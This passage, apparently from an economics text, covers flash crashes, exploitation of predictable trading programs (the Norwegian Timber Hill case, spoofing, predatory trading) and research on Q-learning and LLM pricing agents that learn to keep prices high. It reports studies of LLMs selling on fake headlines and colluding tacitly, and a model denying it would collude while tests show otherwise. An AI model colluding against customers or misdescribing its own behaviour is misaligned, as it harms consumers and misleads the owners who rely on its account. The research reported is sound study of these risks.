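Neither test measures crashes, but small savings can outweigh rare losses. As long as crashes stay small, an investor who saves 0.01 per cent on every trade comes out ahead unless more than one trade in 500 loses 5 per cent in a crash.

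### What small failures reveal about large ones

Suppose each small event has the same chance *p* of growing into a market-wide crash, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no such crash in *n* events is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* events without a crash, 3/*n* is therefore the approximate 95 per cent upper bound on *p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

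The roughly 1,090 trading days from January 2006 to 5 May 2010 contained about 15,000 small events, at 14 a day. None became a crash like the one on 6 May, so the upper bound on *p* was about 1 in 5,000. At that daily rate, the bound still allows a crash as often as every 360 trading days, or about every 17 months. Applying the rule to days gives the same limit, 3/1,090 or about 1 in 360, so counting the small events added nothing to the evidence from four years without a large crash.

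The rule fails when trials are linked. The 444 events in American Airlines shares all happened on one day and probably had much the same cause. If that cause was harmless, all 444 would end harmlessly even if other causes were dangerous. A standard approximation treats *n* linked trials as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the linked trials' outcomes.

| Correlation ρ among 444 events | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
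|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 82 | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

Small events are clearly linked in time. Braun and colleagues found 448 seconds in 2007 and 2008 that contained two or more events. If the 5,529 events had been independent and evenly spread, there would probably have been about one such second. Even if all the events had fallen at random within a single month, there would have been only about 28 such seconds.

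The links also appear to strengthen as more events occur together. Of the 4,962 seconds with at least one event, 9 per cent had a second. Of the seconds with two, 17 per cent had a third, and of those with three, 34 per cent had a fourth. In total, 26 seconds had four or more events, compared with about four if the chance had stayed at 9 per cent at every step. Shared news may explain some of these clusters. In one second on 10 December 2008, eight crashes occurred across several exchanges, all in the shares of energy companies.

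Single-share events are a poor test of what happens in a market-wide fall, because HFTs usually bought when one share fell alone but sold when many fell together. A long record of harmless single-share crashes therefore comes mostly from the conditions in which HFTs help. Exchange rules that pause trading may also have kept some events small. Regulators can learn more from the rarer occasions when several shares fell at once and then stopped falling, especially if they can identify who was still buying.

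## Exploiting predictable algorithms and the pressure to randomise

Most of the falls described so far were unintended. But if a program reacts the same way every time, rivals can learn its reaction and trigger it for profit. Owners can protect themselves by hiding their programs' rules or adding randomness, although both make the programs harder for everyone else to understand.

### Two day traders and a broker's program

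In the winter of 2007–08, two Norwegian day traders separately found the same flaw in a program that the broker Timber Hill used as a market maker. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the program changed its prices after every trade, however small the trade. Information Age reported that Larsen told a newspaper, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves."

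Suppose the program offers to buy a share at 100 kroner and sell at 101. It raises both prices by 1 krone whenever someone buys from it and lowers them by 1 krone whenever someone sells to it.

| Trader's action | Price per share | Program's next buying and selling prices |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 shares | 101 | 101 and 102 |
| Buys 10 shares, four times | 102, 103, 104, 105 | 105 and 106 |
| Sells 1,000 shares | 105 | 104 and 105 |
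| Sells 40 shares | 104 | 103 and 104 |

The trader pays 105,140 kroner, receives 109,160 and makes 4,020. The four small purchases cost little, but they raise the price at which the program buys back the first 1,000 shares. The real traders also did this in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. They chose shares that few other people traded and usually finished within minutes, before anyone could interfere. Prosecutors counted 72 episodes, which earned the two men about 400,000 kroner before fees, or about 5,500 per episode.

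In 2010, a court gave both traders suspended prison sentences for market manipulation. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two in May 2012. All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on manipulation, but the majority, with some doubt, applied a general exception for conduct that lawmakers did not mean to punish. They noted that the men had traded openly and on a small scale, and that Timber Hill had since corrected the flaw. They were also reluctant to make it a crime for others to adapt to an imperfect program, since a firm might reasonably choose one and treat occasional losses as a business cost.

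The dissenting judges answered that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, whereas the program kept producing artificial prices for months. This is a good reason for owners to watch their programs' losses, whatever the law allows. The ruling did not make it legal to manipulate every program. The prosecutor, Knudsen (2012), treated the legality of such manipulation as a question for each case in *Robotsaken*.

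### Detecting a large order

Investors who want many shares usually split the purchase into small orders so that sellers do not raise their prices. The Norwegian judges mentioned this as an accepted practice, even though it misleads others about demand. Traders who use order anticipation try to detect such an investor, without misusing confidential information, and trade before the remaining orders arrive.

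A regular pattern makes this easier. Suppose a fund's program buys 500 shares at the start of every minute. Without the fund, a purchase like that would appear in one minute out of five. A rival who starts with a 1 per cent estimate of the chance that a large buyer is active should raise it to 56 per cent after seeing such a purchase three minutes in a row, and to 97 per cent after five.

*High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) combines the private records of four large investors in Swedish shares with public records of trades by ten HFT firms. On average, each of the 5,136 orders was worth $2.2 million and was split into 156 trades over about four hours. At first the HFTs acted as market makers, selling to investors who were buying. But if an order lasted more than about seven hours, they had usually begun trading in the same direction as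 the investor. Their average position eventually reached about $300,000. The HFTs did not clearly switch sides on similar days when none of the four investors was trading, so they were probably reacting to the orders and not just to market conditions.

Only about a sixth of the buy orders lasted long enough for this to happen, and the HFTs followed most strongly when the investor turned out to have good information. When their trading in the investor's direction was one standard deviation higher, the order cost the investor $4,480 more, but the HFTs made only $850 more. Van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim that the HFTs caused the extra cost. An order based on good news usually becomes more expensive anyway as others learn the news. They also point out that human brokers could see their clients' orders directly, so this kind of trading may have been more common before automation.

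Evidence about causes comes from Canada, where a regulatory change made it more expensive to send messages to exchanges, and HFTs became less active. In *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, Korajczyk and Murphy (2019) found that spreads then widened but large orders moved prices less, especially when the investor was well informed. HFTs therefore seem to make small trades cheaper and large ones more expensive. However, they attribute only a third of the HFTs' competition with large orders to following the investor, and the other two-thirds to HFTs managing their own holdings, for example when an HFT that had sold shares to a fund needed to buy some back. An HFT that trades in the same direction as a fund has therefore not necessarily detected it.

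### Predatory trading

An investor who has been detected can often slow down or stop, but a fund that must repay a loan may have to keep selling. Rivals who know this can profit without knowing anything about the asset's value. In *Predatory Trading*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) model rivals who sell alongside the distressed fund and buy back after the price has fallen.

In a simplified version, each 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by $1, starting from $100. A fund that has to sell 10,000 shares pushes the price steadily down to $90 and receives $950,000. If a predator sells 5,000 borrowed shares at the same pace as the fund's first 5,000, the price reaches $90 when the fund is half finished and $85 when it has sold everything. The predator then buys back 5,000 shares, which raises the price to $90.

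| | No predator | One predator |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | $90 | $85 |
| Fund receives | $950,000 | $912,500 |
| Predator's profit | – | $37,500 |

All of the predator's profit comes from the fund. Traders who would normally buy and steady the price have a reason to sell instead, so liquidity disappears when the fund needs it most. The lower price can also push other funds into distress, which gives predators new targets. Predation is most profitable when the market is illiquid and the fund's position is large compared with what other traders can buy. In the model, predation is also most intense when there are few predators.

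The theory helps explain the 1987 crash, because portfolio insurance made many funds' sales predictable. Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote the official inquiry into the crash, which found that some aggressive institutions sold in anticipation of those sales and caused the insured funds to sell more. They also cite press reports that lenders traded against Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund, when it was close to collapse in 1998. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal, so it doesn't establish how much predatory trading contributed to either crisis.

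### Feeding false signals to programs

Spoofers mislead traders who watch the order book by placing orders they intend to cancel. Trading programs can be easy targets because many use the book to predict prices. Korajczyk and Murphy found that high-frequency traders predict large investors' trades partly from the imbalance between buy and sell orders.

Suppose an order book contains bids for 1,000 shares and offers to sell 1,000, and a market maker's program is selling at $10.02. A spoofer adds an order to sell 5,000 shares at $10.05, a price nobody is likely to accept soon. There are now six times as many shares for sale as buyers want. The program predicts from this that the price will fall and lowers its selling price to $10.01. The spoofer buys from it and cancels the order for 5,000, saving a cent per share.

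Navinder Sarao, the London trader whom the US government accused of contributing to the crash of 6 May 2010, used modified commercial software to do this in the E-mini. According to the CFTC (2016), he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and a proposed settlement included more than $38 million in penalties and a permanent trading ban. NDTV reported that he admitted making at least $12.8 million from the scheme.

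His role in the crash is much less certain than his guilt. According to FIA (2015), the futures industry's trade body, the government alleged that his orders created a "substantial imbalance" in the E-mini's order book. DW's *'Flash crash' trader pleads guilty in US* (2016) went further and reported that his spoofing triggered the crash. But FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* summarises a study by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, who thought it "highly unlikely" that he could have caused it. Like the joint SEC and CFTC report, they blamed market conditions combined with one large, badly executed sale.

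The alleged spoofing lasted about five years and the market crashed like this only once, so the false orders were not enough to cause the crash by themselves. A smaller contribution is harder to rule out, since losing even a few more buyers matters when the feedback factor is close to 1.

LLMs can also react to false news. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three LLMs a fake headline, and all three sold their whole position. They did the same after reading a fake press release that had cost Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Human traders also fell for that hoax, so the experiment does not show that LLMs are more gullible than people.

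Many LLM traders could make the same mistake together, as they did when earlier experiments gave them shared false comments. In a simulated market with 400 traders that behaved like the tested LLMs, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the LLM prevented the crashes. But none of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed described a way to stop trading without waiting for the LLM, and none described checking both where a report came from and whether other sources confirmed it. Firms may have better controls. A rival that wants to mislead a firm using a publicly available LLM can first study that LLM as often as it likes, which is easier than working out a secret program's rule from its orders.

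### Why an exploited player should randomise

A fund buys shares once a day, in either the morning or the afternoon, and a rival tries to buy just before it. The rival gains $100 from the fund if it guesses the right half of the day and loses $100 to the fund if it guesses wrong. This game, known as matching pennies, has no Nash equilibrium in which both players make a fixed choice, because whoever is losing would gain by switching.

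| How often the fund buys in the morning | Rival's best guess | Rival's average gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Morning | $100 |
| 70% of days | Morning | $40 |
| 50% of days | Either | $0 |

At 50 per cent, the rival gains nothing even if it knows the fund's odds. The fund's choices also have to be unpredictable from day to day. A fund that strictly alternates buys in the morning half the time, but a rival that notices the pattern wins $100 every day.

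The best odds are sometimes uneven. Suppose afternoons are busier, so a correct afternoon guess earns the rival only $50, while a correct morning guess earns it $100 and a wrong guess at either time costs it $50. A fund that always buys in the afternoon loses $50 a day. One that tosses a coin loses $25 a day on average, because the rival always guesses morning. Against a rival that learns its odds, the fund does best by buying in the morning on 40 per cent of days, which reduces its average loss to $10 a day. Guessing morning then earns the rival an average of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = $10, and guessing afternoon earns it 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = $10.

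An investor with private information has a similar problem, as Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, show. In their model, the investor knows that an asset is worth *f* dollars more than others expect and buys β*f* shares. Followers then receive an imperfect signal of the size of this order, infer *f* and compete with the investor in a second round of trading. If β is 1,000 and followers see exactly 3,000 shares, they know that *f* is $3. The investor can hide this by adding a random number *z*, so that the order becomes

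*x* = β*f* + *z*

Let σ*f* and σ*z* be the standard deviations of *f* and *z*. If followers see *x* perfectly and know nothing else, their best estimate is

estimated *f* = (*x*/β) × β²σ*f*²/(β²σ*f*² + σ*z*²)

With σ*f* at $2 and σ*z* at 2,000 shares, an order for 3,000 shares now suggests a value of $1.50 instead of $3. The disadvantage is that the investor sometimes buys more or less than the information justifies.

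Yang and Zhu find that the investor should add noise only if the followers' signals are precise enough, but they don't have to be very precise. With ten followers, adding noise is worthwhile even when the typical error in each signal is about as large as the typical imbalance in all the uninformed trading in the market. When there are many followers, more accurate signals can even reduce the followers' profits and increase the investor's. The model has only two rounds of trading, so it is a better guide to the incentive to randomise than to how much noise to add to a real order.

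Real investors appear to respond to detection. In the Swedish data, they cut their share of trading by about half after HFTs began to follow them. Yang and Zhu also cite Sağlam, who found that orders cost more when programs split them into regular sizes or sent them at regular times. This supports irregular trading, but a busy fund may still prefer a regular program that is cheaper to run and easier to check.

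### The cost of being unpredictable

Random behaviour is hard to audit. Suppose a fund tells a regulator that its program chooses between morning and afternoon with equal odds. If the program buys in the morning on six of the first ten days, the regulator learns very little, because a fair coin would give at least six heads in ten tosses 38 per cent of the time. Sixty mornings in 100 days would be stronger evidence against the fund's claim, because a fair coin would give at least 60 heads only about 3 per cent of the time, but collecting that evidence would take months. The fund could instead give the regulator its code and the random numbers it used, so that the regulator can reproduce every decision. Rivals would learn nothing as long as the regulator kept the code and numbers secret.

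Publishing the same information would invite predatory trading. Brunnermeier and Pedersen consider this an argument against very strict disclosure rules, and they report that market makers in London wanted to delay the publication of large trades for this reason. But secrecy prevents lenders and customers from judging a fund's risks for themselves, so they have to trust the fund or its regulator. Rivals also cannot easily tell whether an aggressive move was random or deliberate, which matters for any cooperation that depends on seeing what others do.

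Market makers have more to gain from being predictable, because investors prefer to deal with a firm that reliably offers to trade at reasonable prices. A predictable rule is not always exploitable. Timber Hill could have protected itself without secrecy or randomness if its program had changed prices in proportion to the number of shares traded. In the earlier example, if the program had moved prices by 1 krone for every 1,000 shares, a purchase of 10 shares would have raised them by only 0.01 krone, and the same sequence of trades would have lost the trader about 39 kroner instead of earning 4,020.

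States that want to deter an attack need their rivals to predict at least part of their behaviour. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if the defender does nothing and loses 20 if the defender fights back. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance that the defender fights back is below one in three. A defender that would fight back 80 per cent of the time can deter the attack if the attacker knows this. If the defender keeps its intentions secret and the attacker guesses that the chance is 20 per cent, the attacker expects to gain 4 on average and goes ahead.

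Deterrence can therefore work with a random response, as long as the rival knows roughly how likely it is. If the response is completely predictable, the rival can take anything just too small to provoke it. An enemy who knows where a state's forces are can also attack them first, so a state may want to make clear what it would fight over while keeping its submarines' movements unpredictable.

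## How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

The two petrol stations could keep charging $1.50 because predictable retaliation can deter a price cut, just as it can deter an attack. Pricing programs can also arrive at high prices without being instructed to cooperate or exchanging messages. Economists disagree about whether these programs have learned to punish one another or have failed to learn how to compete.

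### The patience condition

The petrol station calculation has a general form that uses three profits. In each period, a firm earns π_C if both firms keep their prices high, π_D if it undercuts a rival that does not, and π_N if both compete. Economists usually write δ for the weight a firm gives to the next period's profit, which was *d* in the petrol station example. If the rival answers any price cut by competing forever, keeping the price high is at least as profitable as undercutting when

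π_C/(1 − δ) ≥ π_D + δπ_N/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C)/(π_D − π_N)

With profits of 20 from undercutting, 15 from cooperating and 10 from competing, δ must be at least 5/10, or 0.5, for cooperation to last. A firm that undercuts gains 5 once and loses 5 in every later period. At a δ of 0.5, those losses are worth 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 + ..., which adds up to 5. If undercutting earned 30 instead of 20, the threshold would rise to 0.75.

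This calculation assumes that the rival never returns to the high price after being undercut. If the rival competed for only one period before returning, the firm would gain 5 and lose only 5δ, so undercutting would always be profitable. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter undercutting if δ is at least 0.62. The firm must therefore be more patient for a short punishment to deter it than for a permanent one.

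### Learning by trial and error

The condition shows when high prices can last, but not whether programs that know nothing about the market will find them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with simulated firms. In their main experiment, two firms sell similar but not identical products that cost $1 each to make. Firm 1's share of all potential customers depends on both prices:

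share = exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

The final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. For every 100 potential customers, the formula gives these results:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's sales | Firm 2's sales | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 47 | 47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | 37 | 37 | $33.7 | $33.7 |
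| $1.66 | $1.92 | 62 | 22 | $41.0 | $20.2 |

Two firms competing for a single period would each charge $1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge $1.92. If both firms charge $1.92, either one can make the largest immediate profit by cutting its price to $1.66. The patience condition then requires δ to be at least (41.0 − 33.7)/(41.0 − 22.3), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95, so high prices were possible in theory.

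Each firm's program learned by trial and error, using Q-learning. A program could choose from 15 prices, and it remembered only the two prices from the previous period. It could therefore be in 15 × 15 = 225 situations and had to keep 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. Each estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), is the total value of charging price *a* in situation *s* and choosing well from then on. After each period the program updates the one estimate it has just tested:

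new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much weight new experience gets. Take a program with an α of 0.15 whose rival charges $1.92. It cuts its own price to $1.66, an action with an estimated value of 650, and earns 41. In the situation that follows, its best option has an estimated value of 600. The new estimate for the price cut is 0.85 × 650 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 600), or about 644. The cut raised the day's profit, but its estimated value fell because it led to a less profitable situation. In this way a program can learn that undercutting reduces later profits, without any instructions about price wars.

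The programs also have to experiment. At first they choose prices at random, and they do so less often over time. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues analyse most closely, about two-thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million. A session ends when neither program's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. This takes from about 400,000 periods to several million, depending on how much the programs experiment.

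To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues use a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 per cent under competition and 100 per cent under monopoly. In the market above, a profit of $32 is $9.70 more than the competitive profit, and the monopoly profit is $11.40 more, so the index is 85 per cent. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, the average index was between 70 and 90 per cent. In the experiment analysed in detail, it was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

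### Punishment after a forced price cut

To test whether trained programs were cooperating, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to lower its price for a single period. High profits alone would not have shown cooperation, because the programs might have overlooked a profitable price cut. In sessions where both had been charging $1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly $1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the total discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

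After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next period. Prices that were drifting back to their usual level would have risen straight away, so this is good evidence of punishment. The programs never learned to punish forever, probably because they were still experimenting while they learned, and one random price cut would have trapped them in a permanent price war. They learned something closer to the petrol stations' rule of a short price war.

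Two further tests support this interpretation. When the programs could not remember past prices, and so could not punish, their extra profits were small. When δ was 0.35, just below the threshold of 0.39, the profit index was only 16 per cent, and up to 12 percentage points of that could have come from the limited choice of prices. Each program's pricing was the best possible response to the other's in only about half of the sessions, although the average loss from falling short of the best response was about 0.2 per cent.

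### High prices without punishment

Programs can also keep prices high by accident. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study programs that keep one estimate per action and ignore a rival's past behaviour. Suppose two such programs each choose between a high and a low price. The profits of 20, 15 and 10 are the same as before, and a firm whose rival undercuts it earns 5.

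While both programs charge the high price, their estimates of its value are about 15. Occasional experiments with the low price earn 20, so its estimated value rises until one program switches to it. The other now earns 5 and soon switches as well. Both then earn 10, and their estimates for the low price fall. But they rarely try the high price any more, so their estimates for it are still fairly close to 15. Once their estimates for the low price fall below that, they go back to the high one. They tend to switch back together because both have had the same run of low profits.

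Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". The programs cooperate most of the time, and neither threatens the other. The problem disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, which can happen when the market's operator tells it what its other options would have earned. Abada and Lambin (2023) suggest that seemingly collusive results may come from too little exploration.

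Memory makes less difference here than in the study by Calvano and colleagues, whose programs competed when they had no record of past prices. The amount of experimentation may explain the difference. Coupling occurs when experiments are rare, and those programs tried every price many times.

A program can also keep prices high by accident if it ignores competitors when it estimates demand. If both firms in the table raise their prices from $1.47 to $1.92, each one's sales fall from 47 to 37. If only one firm raised its price, its sales would fall to 13. The program may therefore estimate from the smaller drop that customers care little about price. Calvano and colleagues report that other researchers call such results "collusion by mistake".

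Prices can rise without any learning when one firm reprices faster than its rival, a case that Brown and MacKay (2021) study. Their programs react to a rival's latest price but, as Banchio and Mantegazza point out, do not improve with experience. Suppose firm 1 in the table changes its price once a week, and firm 2 can respond within minutes. Firm 1 knows that it cannot undercut firm 2 for long, so its best price is about $1.63. Firm 2 then charges $1.54 because that price earns it the most that week, not to punish firm 1. Both prices are above $1.47, and the firms earn $23.7 and $29.1 instead of $22.3 each.

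Customers pay more in all of these cases, but the high prices are not equally likely to last. A firm can profit by undercutting a rival that does not retaliate, so Calvano and colleagues expect firms to discard programs that miss such opportunities. That may be too optimistic, because a firm whose profits are already above the competitive level has little reason to look for faults in its program. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) also cites research in which simple adaptive programs raised firms' profits substantially, which gives firms good reason to adopt them.

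### Training time and special conditions

With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to finish learning, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how this type of program works and were unconvinced that it threatens competition. They saw "no immediate reason for alarm" in the first version of the paper and took a similar view in the later journal version.

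Part of the objection is that the programs learn to cooperate too late for the firm to benefit. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, a dollar earned 100 periods from now is worth less than a cent today. A firm that discounts the future this much gains almost nothing from cooperation that begins after several hundred thousand periods. If periods are very short, a δ closer to 1 is more realistic, but Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning works less well when δ is very close to 1.

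The objection also concerns the conditions of the experiment, in which the firms use the same algorithm with the same settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. They also keep using the algorithm although, according to den Boer and colleagues, the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. Rivals would probably need an explicit agreement to match their choices this closely, and the programs would then only be carrying out an ordinary cartel.

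Calvano and colleagues had anticipated some of these criticisms. Their programs' profits began to rise long before training ended. A firm could also train its program in a simulated market, where a whole session takes a few seconds of computing time. But a program trained this way learns to cooperate with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the average profit index dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time, which is still probably tens of thousands of periods.

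In some respects, the conditions also matter less than the objection implies. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) found that Q-learning programs can learn to collude when they take turns setting prices. As the number of available prices grew, they more often settled into price cycles that stayed above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues' programs also kept prices high when the firms had different costs or when demand varied at random. They did worst when a competitor entered and left the market at random. The profit index then fell below 60 per cent, and undercutting was often profitable.

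None of this makes it likely that shops using plain Q-learning would learn to cooperate in a live market soon enough for it to be useful. This objection is much weaker for programs that start with some information about prices and competitors.

### Language models as price setters

LLMs are programs of this kind because they are trained on text before a firm first uses them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put LLMs in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Later versions of the paper, the most recent dated August 2026, extend the experiments.

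In each run, two LLMs set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each received its firm's production cost, a price above which nobody would buy, both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. It also wrote notes for itself to read in the next period. The LLMs could not communicate except through prices, and their instructions did not mention that the competitor was a program. The main experiment used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor.

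Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the LLM to explore. One included a reminder not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times.

Prices were above the competitive level in both cases. They were substantially higher with the reminder about profitability, in some runs even above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for three other sets of runs. The profit index is the one Calvano and colleagues defined.

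| Runs | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | $1.47 | 0% |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | $1.69 | 55% |
| The same, also told to prefer earlier profits | $1.69 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, reminded about profitability | $1.79 | 43% |
| Monopoly level | $1.92 | 100% |

The objection about training time largely doesn't apply to these LLMs. They needed 300 periods or fewer, which is less than a year even if prices change only once a day. The objection about special conditions still partly applies, because both firms always used the same LLM. But prices also stayed high when demand varied, when one firm had a better product and when the two firms' instructions differed. Two firms using the same LLM is also more plausible than two firms using identical Q-learning settings, since a few companies supply most of the leading models.

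The small difference in wording seems to have changed which considerations the LLM emphasized. With the reminder about profitability, it wrote more often in its notes about holding prices steady and avoiding price wars, and less often about undercutting and exploring, than it did with the other instructions. The wording did not give it new information. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether undercutting usually increases sales, it answered yes every time under both sets of instructions.

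To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an LLM's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Notes about avoiding price wars are therefore one cause of the high prices, although 4 cents is a small part of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels.

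It is less clear that the LLMs punished price cuts strongly enough to deter them. When the instructions included the reminder about profitability, a 10-cent cut by one firm was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period, and the effect roughly halved each period after that. In this market, a firm that dropped its price from $1.80 to $1.70 for one period would gain about $2.80 per 100 potential customers and lose only about $1.10 through such a response. This rough calculation uses average reactions to everyday price changes, and the LLMs may respond more harshly to a large cut. But it suggests that they avoided undercutting more than their rival's behaviour justified. When LLMs with different instructions competed, the one told that lower prices sell more earned more than its rival, so an owner could have a reason to choose the more aggressive wording.

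The LLMs also departed from what the formula might suggest when they were told that earlier profits are always better than later ones. Prices stayed almost unchanged, and the notes mentioned price wars more often. However, the instruction did not specify how much better earlier profits are. A firm with a δ of 0.9 also prefers them, and it is still patient enough to cooperate.

How high prices go depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. The reminder about profitability again led to higher prices, and 76 per cent of those runs ended above the competitive level. With the other instructions, the average price was slightly below the competitive level, so it did not count as cooperation. Adding a warning to the instructions reduced high prices but did not eliminate them.

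Asking a pricing program about collusion may not reveal whether it will keep prices high. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. A shop owner could accept that answer in good faith, give the program an ordinary instruction to maximise profit, and still charge customers more than competition would allow. Testing the program against a simulated rival, with the exact instructions the shop intends to use, would be a much better check.

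## How common and how robust algorithmic price cooperation is

Experiments show that pricing programs can keep prices high in a simulated market. To learn how often this happens in real markets, researchers need to know which firms use the software and what prices would have been without it. Petrol markets have been the best place to study this, because some countries publish every station's prices.

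### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report each price change immediately to a government unit, which shares the prices with price-comparison apps. Self-learning pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses the reported prices from 2016 to 2018 to test whether the software raised stations' margins, the gap between the retail price before tax and the wholesale price.

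The records do not show which stations used the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from abrupt changes in pricing. They looked at how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it responded to a rival. For each measure they found the week with the clearest break, and if at least two breaks came within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. They identified 3,323 adopters, over half of them in the spring or summer of 2017. At stations where the frequency of price changes shifted, it rose from six a day to nine on average, and where the response time shifted, it fell from 64 minutes to 54.

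Stations that adopted tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so simply comparing them with other stations would have been misleading. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may pay for training or equipment, which makes adoption more likely for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

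| Situation | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| A station with no rival in its postcode adopts | No significant change |
| A station with rivals in its postcode adopts | Up 0.9 cents a litre |
| One of the two stations in a postcode adopts | No change |
| Both stations in a postcode adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 per cent |

If the software had only improved stations' predictions of demand, a station without rivals should have gained too. The pattern therefore suggests that it weakened competition. Where both stations adopted the software, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on 50 litres.

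Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits the idea that the programs gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable. At nine changes a day, a station sets about 3,300 prices in a year, far fewer than the 850,000 periods that simulated Q-learning programs needed. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that commercial programs first train on past data, which may account for the difference.

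The 38 per cent estimate rests on few markets. Of nearly 1,300 postcodes with two stations, only 69 went from one adopter to two, and in about 30 more both stations seem to have adopted in the same month. The estimate also changed between versions. A 2020 draft by Assad gave a rise of 28 per cent. Clark and Ershov describe a later version that used four pricing habits and counted about 20 per cent of stations as adopters, down from 30 per cent. They give a rise of almost 40 per cent for markets with two or three stations, while MSI's (2024) announcement of a talk by Ershov gives 30 per cent. In the published *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) still report the main finding, that margins in such markets rise only if every station adopts.

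A more serious weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from prices and then used that inference to explain prices. If a brand changed its pricing policy in 2017 for some other reason, its stations could have shown both the signs of adoption and higher margins. Predicting adoption from the brand's other stations would not remove this problem.

The software may also have raised prices without learning to punish price cuts, through the fast automatic responses that Brown and MacKay model in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. But in their model prices can also rise when only one firm has the better technology, and German margins did not change when only one firm had the software.

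### Evidence from other countries

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) found only a handful of Swedish petrol stations that used AI. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This does not contradict the German result, because with so few adopters, a station that uses AI will rarely have a rival that also uses it. Programs that follow fixed rules were much more common, and three of Sweden's four major chains bought them from outside suppliers.

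An official Brazilian study of petrol stations using Aprix's pricing software found a modest price increase and a risk of coordination, according to Truth on the Market's *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (2026). The study did not establish that there was a cartel, and it did not rule out other explanations for the stations' higher prices.

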